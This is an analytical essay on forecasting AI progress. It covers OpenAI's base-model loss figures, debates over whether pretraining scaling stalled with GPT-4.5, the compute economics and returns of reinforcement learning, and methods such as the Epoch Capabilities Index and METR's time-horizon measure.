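Test scores depend on post-training as well as on the base model. A cleaner check became possible on 22 November 2026, when Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models. The test data is a fixed snapshot of the company's internal code, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI's researchers had relied on it for years because the code is not on the internet, where a model could have memorised it. In the conversation that Lockwood transcribed, one of the researchers joked that a model is its "monorepo loss", its loss on the company's single large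 code repository.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, soon announced that OpenAI had allowed Microsoft to test its own model, MAI-2 Base, on the same data. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the losses of both companies' models. The table converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probability that the model assigned to the correct next token.

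| Base model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.913 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.82–0.85 (estimate) | 43–44% |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 44% |
| GPT-6.2 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased OpenAI model | 0.732 | 48% |

The range for GPT-4.5, 0.82 to 0.85, is an estimate from other models. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 is about level with GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026, on OpenAI's chart. The losses of OpenAI's models were then falling by about 0.156 a year, according to METR's fit, and working back seven months from the two latest models at that rate gives the range. Microsoft's result supports a figure near the lower end, because Suleyman puts the base model of the later GPT-5.6 Sol close to 0.819, and GPT-5.5 was probably only somewhat worse than its successor.

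The loss therefore fell by 0.073 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and by about 0.06 to 0.09 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. A fitted line can be off by a few hundredths for a single model, so we cannot tell which step was larger, but they appear to have been similar in size. Lowering the loss by 0.06 per token makes a correct 20-token line of code about 3.3 times as likely.

The Chinchilla exponents imply that, if both steps were tenfold increases in compute, the second should reduce the loss by 66–70% as much as the first, or about 0.05. GPT-4.5 seems to have done at least that well, and better training methods could explain any improvement beyond that.

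However, the same calculation fails when extended further. If each tenfold step reduces the loss by 66–70% as much as the previous step, all the steps after GPT-4 can remove only another 0.14 to 0.17, so the lowest the loss can go is between 0.74 and 0.77. The loss of OpenAI's unreleased model is already below that, at 0.732. The exponents from DeepMind's general text gave a reasonable answer one step ahead, but they evidently do not describe OpenAI's code well enough for a long extrapolation.

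### Problems with the loss figures

All of these losses were measured on code. That was a natural choice for OpenAI, but GPT-4.5's most visible improvements were in factual knowledge and writing, which the loss on code may not measure well. The result also depends on how much of the training data is code. Raschka mentions this share as one of the unglamorous choices that may bring further gains from pretraining. If OpenAI increased it in 2026, part of the rapid fall in loss since then may not reflect a general improvement.

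The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, may also have changed. OpenAI used one for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and a newer one from GPT-4o onwards. The loss is an average per token, and a tokenizer that divides the same code into fewer, longer tokens makes each one harder to predict. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this.

Suppose the new tokenizer uses 5% fewer tokens for the test code, and GPT-4.5's loss is 0.85. The equivalent loss with the old tokenizer is 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81, so the improvement on GPT-4 is about 0.10 instead of 0.06. Without this correction, GPT-4.5 would look worse than it was. Comparisons between GPT-4.5 and later models that used the same tokenizer would not need it.

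Suleyman suggests measuring the loss per byte of text, which makes models with different tokenizers comparable:

bits per byte = (total loss over the text) / (ln 2 × number of bytes in the text)

Microsoft didn't need this correction because MAI-2 Base uses OpenAI's tokenizer. Microsoft's result is useful mainly because a second company ran the test. The result does not verify OpenAI's figures, and Microsoft could take part only because OpenAI gave it access to private code.

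The chart has no compute axis, so outsiders also cannot tell whether OpenAI is getting more or less from each tenfold increase in compute than it did with GPT-4.5.

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve, with its long slow decline and sudden acceleration in 2026, could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and adds that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out data. An artefact could arise if AI systems wrote part of the test code, because later models trained on similar AI-written code would predict it unusually well. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about the snapshot to rule this out. An artefact that affects only the 2026 models would not directly change the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, but it would make the GPT-4.5 estimate less reliable because that estimate works backwards from the 2026 models.

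Pachocki also expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI's losses keep falling at METR's rate from 0.732 in late November 2026, they will enter that range around February 2027 and leave it by about the end of March. He does not claim to know what the capabilities will be. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the chart. For example, nobody could have worked out from an exact forecast of GPT-4.5's loss that it would improve so much on SimpleQA and so little on SWE-bench Verified.

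### Did scaling fail?

GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4 and scored clearly higher than other models without reasoning training, which suggests that larger models had not stopped improving. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, an essay with plots of successive GPT models, argues that bigger base models are still worth having, partly because reinforcement learning works better on them. TBPN Digest's *Pre-training isn't dead* (2025) summarises a similar argument that GPT-4.5's scores fell close to a log-linear curve, slightly above it in some areas and slightly below it in others.

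A reader of the essay objected that post-training had become more effective between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5, and perhaps more focused on these tests, so a line through the models' scores doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. The reader thought this was very hard to settle without access to the base models. OpenAI's losses later partly settled the question, because they measure the base models directly and show about the expected improvement.

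Ord was not convinced by such arguments in 2025. In an online discussion of his work on scaling, a reader raised a comment by Vladimir Nesov, who follows the construction of AI data centres. Nesov calculated that computing power available for the largest training runs was growing about 12-fold every two years, from 24,000 chips in 2022 to 100,000 much faster ones in 2024 and perhaps 400,000 even faster ones in 2026. On this view, GPT-4.5 was an ordinary step in a series, and the next step was already under construction.

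Ord replied that Nesov knew a lot about compute but had not connected the details into a point that contradicted him. He thought Nesov was arguing that GPT-4.5 was on trend. Ord did not believe this, and he doubted that OpenAI did either. Another participant questioned the sharp distinction between predicting text and being useful. A model has to represent something about the world to predict data well, so lower loss and better performance on real tasks are not wholly separate.

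People disagree about this partly because they have different trends in mind. GPT-4.5 was roughly on the trend in loss, as far as the published figures can show. It was probably below the trend OpenAI hoped for, if Epoch AI is right that the company had meant to call this model GPT-5. Reports that OpenAI's staff were disappointed are good evidence of what they hoped for, but not of whether the scaling law held, because the law doesn't predict that ten times the compute will feel like a new generation.

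Later models are evidence against a hard limit near GPT-4.5's level, because OpenAI's losses have since fallen well below it. But OpenAI did not release another model that matched GPT-4.5's loss until GPT-5.5, about 14 months later. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart. A forecaster who expected every new model to have a larger and better base than the last would have been wrong for most of that time.

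### Did users care less about the improvement?

There is better evidence that the loss improved as expected but users didn't value the gain much. A preference rate of around 60% means people still preferred GPT-4o's answer about two times in five. Someone who asks a chatbot to rewrite an email may find both answers good enough, and making fewer errors on obscure facts would rarely improve the result. The gain on SimpleQA would matter more to someone who relies on the answers without checking them.

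GPT-4.5 cost 15 to 30 times as much per token as GPT-4o, which made its small gains harder to justify. For mathematics and much programming, o1 was more capable and cheaper per token, though reasoning models use more tokens per answer. Interconnects found GPT-4.5 reliable but not worth paying more for, and called it "ahead of its time" because OpenAI had scaled it up too far to serve cheaply. Interconnects also expected most models in use to reach GPT-4.5's scale, and to be fast, in as little as a year.

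One weakness of this explanation is that GPT-4 was also expensive and, by Karpathy's account, its advantages were also hard to find at first, yet users came to value it highly. Something else must have been different in 2025.

### Were people comparing it with the wrong model?

The main difference was the competition. When GPT-4 came out, the obvious comparison was GPT-3.5. By the time GPT-4.5 came out, almost nobody was still using the original GPT-4, and people compared the new model with GPT-4o and reasoning models.

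On GPQA, the size of the improvement depends on which model a user switched from. GPT-4 scored 35.7%, GPT-4o 53.6% and GPT-4.5 71.4%. GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4 is 1.5 in log-odds, but GPT-4o had achieved about half of that nine months earlier, at a fraction of the price. GPT-4.5 answered twice as many questions correctly as GPT-4, but fewer than o3-mini, which scored 79.7%.

Reasoning training had also changed what people expected from a new model. GPT-4.5 scored four times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, which would have been remarkable a year earlier, but o3-mini scored 87.3%. In log-odds, o3-mini's gain over GPT-4o was about 2.4 times GPT-4.5's, and it came mostly from reasoning training.

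A forecaster in January 2025 could have anticipated part of this disappointment, because o1 and GPT-4o were available and their scores were public. The forecast of 65% on GPQA was already below o1's score. Extrapolating from GPT-4 gave a fairly good estimate of what GPT-4.5 could do, but predicting how people would receive it also required forecasting the best alternative on the day it came out.

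## When the successor is trained in a different way

A trend in one input stops being useful for forecasting when developers start to rely on another. The forecast for GPT-4.5 worked fairly well because OpenAI put its extra compute into pretraining, as it had for earlier models. The same method would have failed for GPT-5, released less than six months later, because much of that model's improvement came from reasoning training.

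### Two inputs that the loss leaves out

In reasoning training, the developer gives the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as competition mathematics or programming tasks with automatic tests. The model writes several long chains of steps for each problem, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the chains that reached a correct answer more likely.

The second input is the compute a model uses while answering, also called inference compute. Each token takes a similar amount of compute to produce, so a model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses about 20 times as much as one that writes 1,000.

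Neither input affects the pretraining loss, because the base model has to give a probability for each next token immediately, without writing intermediate steps.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expresses the benefit of both inputs as an equivalent increase in pretraining compute. It fits an S-curve relating OpenAI models' test scores to their pretraining compute, then uses the curve to estimate how many times more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The estimate was about 9x on GPQA. Across three benchmarks and models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the estimates ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of about 10x. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were compared with.

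Researchers disagree about how much of this gain comes from the training and how much from the longer answers. Epoch AI compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, to the previous Claude and found that training and longer answers contributed about equally. In a 10x gain, each would then contribute a factor of about 3. Toby Ord used Epoch AI's data on the same models and concluded that longer answers contributed much more. The split affects cost forecasts because a developer pays for training once but for longer answers every time someone asks a question.

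The gain also depends on the task. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined. Models gained little at creative writing, for example, or at guessing where someone took a photograph.

### How GPT-5 could use less compute

Epoch AI estimates that until about September 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Reasoning training then made extra post-training far more useful, and tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. OpenAI could therefore get the same improvement for a hundredth of the price. For a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, tripling the post-training costs another $4 million, while tripling the pretraining costs another $400 million.

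The developer could also use the new post-training methods to make a cheaper model. If these methods improve performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining, the developer can spend $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training to match the performance that previously took $200 million and $2 million. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million. According to Epoch AI, this is how GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search, with less training compute.

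OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, and all the figures in this account are estimates or illustrations.

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training compute before late 2024 | About 1% of pretraining | Estimate for most language models |
| Pretraining that the new methods replace | About 10x | Rough estimate from a few benchmarks, with a range of 1x to 100x |
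| Cost of pretraining GPT-4.5 | $200 million | Illustration |
| Cost of pretraining an equally good model | $20 million | The same illustration, divided by ten |
| GPT-5's training compute | Less than GPT-4.5's | Inference, with no figure |

The $200 million estimate for GPT-4.5 is probably too low. At the compute price used earlier, its roughly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $450 million, and Epoch AI itself expects the cost to be slightly below Grok 4's $500 million. The argument holds as long as the ratios are roughly right.

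OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and enough good training problems, which are all bigger constraints for a larger model. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

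The comparison also depends on what counts as training compute. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a small one, and someone could reasonably count part of the large model's compute towards the small one. If OpenAI did this for GPT-5, a broad enough definition could put GPT-5's training compute above GPT-4.5's.

### What an extrapolation would have got wrong

Someone extrapolating from version numbers would have multiplied GPT-4's compute by 100 and predicted about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5. Transformer similarly estimates that a GPT-5 on the old trend would have used 10²⁷ FLOP. If GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, the prediction of 2 × 10²⁷ was at least ten times too high. If OpenAI used the full tenfold saving in Epoch AI's illustration, the prediction was about 100 times too high.

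A forecaster who knew GPT-5's training compute in advance and put it into a trend fitted to older models would have wrongly predicted a model weaker than GPT-4.5. This forecast would have been less accurate than one based on a worse estimate of the compute.

Forecasters could have corrected this forecast by using effective compute, but only if they had included a gain of about 10x from reasoning. They could have estimated that gain in early 2025, when o1's scores were public, but in 2023 nobody outside the companies had the data to do so.

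Pretraining compute had become a less reliable guide to capability before reasoning models appeared. The blogger tmychow points out that GPT-4o and Claude 3.6 Sonnet were an eighth to a quarter the size of GPT-4 but about as good or better, because of better data at the end of training and better post-training.

### How long the cheap growth could last

The compute used for reasoning training grew very quickly at first because it started from almost nothing. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much reasoning compute as o1 and released it four months after o1. In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on this stage was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

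Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* collects the few available figures for other developers' models.

| Model | Compute for reinforcement learning | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Under 10²⁰ FLOP | Under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | About 10²³ FLOP | Under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 6 × 10²³ FLOP | About 20% |

Microsoft and Nvidia first trained their models on reasoning that stronger models had written, which may explain why so little reinforcement learning was enough. DeepSeek-R1 is probably the best guide to o1, since their scores were very similar.

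Suppose a leading developer started with the 6 × 10²³ FLOP of reasoning training used for DeepSeek-R1, when the largest training runs used 10²⁶. If reasoning training grew tenfold every four months and the largest runs grew 4x a year, reasoning training would catch up in about 11 months. After that, it could grow no faster than total training compute. Epoch AI expected reasoning training to catch up within perhaps a year, and xAI apparently got there in only months. In July 2025, the company showed a chart suggesting that it had used as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pretraining.

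The table holds pretraining at 100 units. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds little to the total budget until reinforcement learning makes up a large part of it.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in total from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | – |
| 10 | 110 | 1.09x |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8x |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5x |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2x |

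The first two increases together double the total, and the next two multiply it by about 50. Someone who extrapolated the improvement from o1 to o3 without looking at the budget would have missed that later increases raise the total much more.

Besides money, reasoning training needs varied problems of the right difficulty, with answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI doubts that developers can find, write or generate enough such problems to continue indefinitely.

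### The returns to reinforcement learning

Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute also raises scores rather little. He compared two curves that OpenAI had published for o1's score on AIME. Multiplying inference compute by 100 raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while multiplying reinforcement learning compute by 100 raised it from about 33% to 66%, a gain about half as large. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 shows a similar rise, from 26% to 88%, over a 10,000-fold increase.

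Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pretraining. Earlier estimates suggested that 1,000 times the inference compute gives about the same gain as 100 times the training compute. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as inference does for the same gain, matching a GPT generation would take a million times the reinforcement learning compute. One reason it needs so much more is that a model in pretraining learns from every token, while in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens before finding out only whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

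He concluded that companies could increase reinforcement learning by another 10x before further increases became expensive. A month later, his revised version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, allowed for "a further 10x or 100x".

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's slopes come from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Ord had partly answered this in a revised version that used a labelled copy of the o1 chart. Epoch AI's stronger point is that better algorithms can change the slope. In one set of experiments at much smaller scale than o1, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold steps, so Ord's 10,000x would become 100x.

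Log-odds give another check on the millionfold estimate. On OpenAI's charts, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added about 0.7 to the log-odds of success on AIME. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, a roughly tenfold increase in pretraining, added an average of 1.2 across six tests, and GPT-4.5 gained 1.7 over GPT-4o on AIME. A tenfold increase in pretraining would then add as much as 1.7 to 2.5 tenfold increases in reinforcement learning, compared with three in Ord's estimate and at most one in Epoch AI's account of GPT-5. This check is crude because the GPT models also gained from better methods, and because reinforcement learning works best on tests like AIME.

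These exchange rates imply different ways to divide training compute. If a score rises by *a* for each unit of ln(pretraining compute) and by *b* for each unit of ln(reinforcement-learning compute), the score is highest when reinforcement learning gets *b*/(*a* + *b*) of the total compute.

| Estimate | Tenfold steps in reinforcement learning equal to one in pretraining | Best share for reinforcement learning |
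|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, early reasoning training | 1 or fewer | 50% or more |
| Log-odds comparison | 1.7–2.5 | 29–37% |
| Ord | 3 | 25% |

All three estimates imply that a developer using 1% of its compute for reinforcement learning should increase that share. Two of them imply that a developer already splitting its compute evenly between pretraining and reinforcement learning, as xAI apparently did, should move some back to pretraining. The calculation ignores the higher cost of running a larger model.

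### Longer answers and their cost

Ord argues that if further reinforcement learning is too expensive, companies will have to rely on longer answers, which raise the cost of every use. The first reasoning models added about 1% to training costs but could need 30 times as much compute per answer.

Epoch AI responds that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that costs generally fall 5–10x a year. At 10x a year, a task that costs $50,000 at first would cost $500 two years later. Part of the decline may come from small models that do better on benchmarks than in practice.

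*Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* makes a separate objection. Suppose one model uses $5 of compute on a job for which a person would charge $100, and its successor uses $50 of compute on a $1,000 job. The successor uses ten times as much compute but still costs 5% as much as a person. It can do a larger job, but this improvement does not bring AI any closer to costing more than human labour.

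### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Ord had to read slopes from company charts because few researchers had measured how reinforcement learning scales. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the following S-curve to the performance of a model as its reinforcement-learning compute *C* grows:

score = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀)/(1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the score before reinforcement learning and *A* is the ceiling. *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and *B* determines how steep the curve is.

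For example, with a starting score of 20%, a ceiling of 80% and a *B* of 1, the score is 25% at a tenth of *C*ₘ, 50% at *C*ₘ and 75% at ten times *C*ₘ. Extending this nearly straight line to a hundred times *C*ₘ would predict 99%, but the formula gives 79%.

A forecaster needs data from near the ceiling to predict it, and most researchers can't afford such long runs. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a simple logarithmic line and finds that both fit the observed runs almost perfectly. Predictions for mathematics and for average scores were highly reliable up to twice the compute used in the fit, while predictions for coding and planning varied more. That range is too short to help much in forecasting a successor that might use ten times as much compute.

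The ceiling also depends on the base model. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with lower pretraining loss performed better after reinforcement learning, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.99. The correlation was strongest in the models that had received the most reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more tokens also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss also predicted the ceiling for the one model size with enough data to estimate it.

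The pretraining loss may therefore help predict how well a model will perform after reinforcement learning. These results also suggest that a reinforcement-learning curve measured on one base model will underestimate the performance of a better one.

The best division of compute may therefore change as budgets grow. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that pretraining should receive the largest share, and that the best share for reinforcement learning rises and then falls as the total budget grows. The finding comes from a simplified model of training, so it is weak evidence about the largest runs, but it is a reason not to expect reinforcement learning's share to keep growing.

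### Did GPT-6 use more compute?

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that post-training could not keep growing tenfold every few months for much more than a year, and that once post-training was a large part of training compute, OpenAI would have to increase the total again. Epoch AI warned that shortages of pretraining data or problems with reinforcement learning could prevent that increase.

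The available evidence suggests the forecast was right. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and described it as the product of its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Siegler quotes OpenAI's Aidan Clark as saying it was the first time the company had pretrained on more than 100,000 chips at its Texas site.

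OpenAI has given no figure in FLOP, but the number of chips allows a rough estimate. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, identified them as Grace Blackwell hardware. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 25% utilisation, 100,000 of them would pass GPT-4.5's 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks and reach about 5 × 10²⁶ in three months. The length of the run is unknown, and lower-precision arithmetic could raise the total.

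The version-number rule fails again for GPT-6. Another factor of 100 after GPT-5 would put it at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 400 times the three-month estimate. Epoch AI thought a run of that size would become feasible only around 2030.

OpenAI's losses also suggest renewed progress in pretraining, because they fell much faster from February 2026, and neither reinforcement learning nor longer answers could have caused that. Brockman told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that a coming model, code-named Spud, was a new pretrained base that drew on perhaps two years of research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits investment in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

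Epoch AI's explanation is harder to check than its prediction because OpenAI has not said how it divided Astra's compute. tmychow had given other reasons to expect larger base models. Reinforcement learning has to cover many subjects separately and can make a model worse at unrelated tasks. Long reasoning is also expensive, so a larger model that needs fewer tokens can eventually be cheaper to use. Someone who predicted from GPT-5 a long period of small base models and ever more reinforcement learning would have been wrong within a year.

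### Does further progress need new ideas?

Some critics think moving compute between these methods will not be enough, because the methods all share the same basic limits. Three well-known researchers make versions of this argument, but their predictions differ.

Ilya Sutskever said in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. He expected current methods to keep improving for a while and then stop, and did not think 100 times more scale would transform everything. His main reason was that models generalise far worse than people do. He thought a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

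The 2026 results are evidence against reading Sutskever as predicting that progress was about to stop. OpenAI reports that its models began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems when it moved to one with a loss of about 0.76. But OpenAI credits long-term research as well as compute for its lower losses, which fits Sutskever's view that research would matter more. Even the low end of his 5-to-20-year estimate has not passed, and high test scores do not show that models can now learn from as little experience as people do.

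Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, argues that predicting text cannot give a system an adequate understanding of the physical world. He wants systems that learn an abstract model of their surroundings and use it to plan. In January 2025, he predicted that something else would replace the current type of language model in three to five years, which can be checked between 2028 and 2030.

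Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had "definitively answered" how far text models can go, and that they would lead to AGI. He has an obvious interest in saying so. Astra's results in software and mathematics are evidence against a broad claim that language models cannot plan, but they barely test LeCun's claim about the physical world. OpenAI has stopped offering video generation but continues the research for robotics, which Brockman says is still partly in the research phase.

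The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that making neural networks larger will not by itself stop them from inventing facts and reasoning unreliably. He wants developers to combine them with explicit symbolic reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which would be very surprising if language models could not reason reliably about difficult problems. Marcus could answer that reasoning training depends on programs that check answers, and that these programs partly supply the symbolic component he asked for.

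Scores on unfamiliar tasks are more relevant to all three critics but harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that Astra got this score with OpenAI's own features for managing context, and 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up. Even the lower score is strong evidence that these models can handle some new situations, but the gap shows how much the result depends on the software around the model.

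Everyday reliability remains uncertain. Axios noted at Astra's release that nobody knew how well it would do advanced work without critical errors, and Siegler complained that his computer still could not automatically get his mother home from the airport. In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord says that reinforcement learning works only for skills whose results can be checked and that companies care enough about to train. Benchmarks mostly test such skills, so they may overstate progress on other skills.

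### Can one method follow another indefinitely?

A common reply to all these objections is that progress from every method follows an S-curve, and a new curve can begin before the old one flattens. Reasoning training arrived when many people thought pretraining had stalled, and pretraining improved again when reasoning training was becoming expensive. On this view, a forecaster can extend the overall trend without knowing which method will come next.

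However, language models have gone through only one or two changes in training method, and even if new methods usually arrived in time, a long forecast would be uncertain. If a trend needs a new method every two years and each has an 80% chance of arriving in time, the trend has only a 51% chance of lasting through three changes.

The reply becomes unfalsifiable if its defenders set no deadline and accept any source of progress as the next method. They can then explain any slowdown by saying that the next method is late. The claim that progress needs new ideas can also be unfalsifiable, because a critic can count anything that works, including reasoning training, as a new idea.

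A testable forecast needs a measure, a minimum rate of improvement and a date. Ord's forecast has dates but no rate. Asked whether steady progress through 2026 would show that a new S-curve had begun, he said he expected only a little slowing that year, because reinforcement learning still had room to grow, and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He also said he would not be surprised if METR's time horizons kept rising partly because companies spent more on each answer, so a fair test of his forecast would have to compare models at the same cost per task.

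## Extending measured capability, and how past forecasts did

A forecaster can plot a measure of capability against release dates and extend the line, without modeling budgets, losses or training methods. This helps when developers change how they train models, because the line already includes the gains from pretraining, reasoning training and better methods. But the method needs a measure that stays usable for years, and single benchmarks saturate too quickly.

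### One scale from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around saturation by joining benchmarks together. Ho and colleagues describe the method. Each model has a capability *C*, each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and the model's expected score is:

score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

The function σ is the standard S-curve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steep if the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard.

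Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, then fitted the model capabilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best reproduced them. No single test can compare GPT-2 with o3, since GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath and o3 would score nearly 100% on WinoGrande. But many models in between have been scored on both an easy test and a harder one, which makes it possible to place GPT-2 and o3 on the same scale.

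The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit size, so the team set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. GPT-4.5 covered almost half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although o1 was already ahead at 2.28. Epoch AI's published index uses the same method with larger units.

The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year (95% confidence interval: 0.45 to 0.67). Putting the higher capability back into the formula gives a forecast for a single benchmark. If GPT-5 scores 50% on a test with a slope of 4, a model 0.55 units better should score σ(4 × 0.55), or 90%.

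A single number cannot describe a model that is much better at some things than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability implied, while several Claude models did worse than expected on a test of locating photographs. The method also probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them yet, so forecasts for them will tend to be too low.

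Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a more basic objection. To say that progress is speeding up, we need a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. He argues that AI capability has no such scale. The same models can improve in a straight line on Epoch AI's index and exponentially in the length of the tasks they complete. This objection doesn't apply to a forecast that a model will reach a certain score by a certain date, but a claim that AI is getting better twice as fast may be true only on the chosen scale.

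### How METR derives a time horizon

METR's time horizon has units that people can interpret. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. AI agents then attempt every task several times, and METR fits this curve to each model's results:

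chance of success = σ(β × (ln *h* − ln *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β determines how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon follows from the same curve:

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. With *h* at 12 hours, the 80% horizon would be 3 hours if β were 1, but only about 1.2 hours if β were 0.6. A forecast of "day-long tasks" is therefore hard to interpret without a success rate.

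The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can run by itself. Agents usually finish much faster than people. A model doesn't have an even chance on every task at its horizon length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also vary with the kind of work, and METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

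### The warning above 16 hours

In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The curve's halfway point is easy to locate if a model fails many tasks longer than *h*. If the model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the halfway point lies at or beyond the end of the measured range, and its estimate depends on the curve's assumed shape.

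Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and just five of those had times from people who had done them (METR, 2026). *how to game the metr plot* points out that there were also only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where most of the progress of 2025 took place.

Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much the result can move. METR (2026) recalculated its horizon under other reasonable assumptions.

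| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours |
| Correct for errors in the task lengths | About 8 hours (5 to 12) |

In the second row, better results on short tasks surprisingly lower the horizon. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallow. Without those failures, the curve can fall more steeply and reach 50% at a shorter task length.

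Estimates of how fast AI time horizons grow are more robust than estimates of how long the horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, including the uncertainty in the time humans take on tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size equals about 1.2 doublings, so if horizons double every four months, it shifts the date of a milestone by only about five months.

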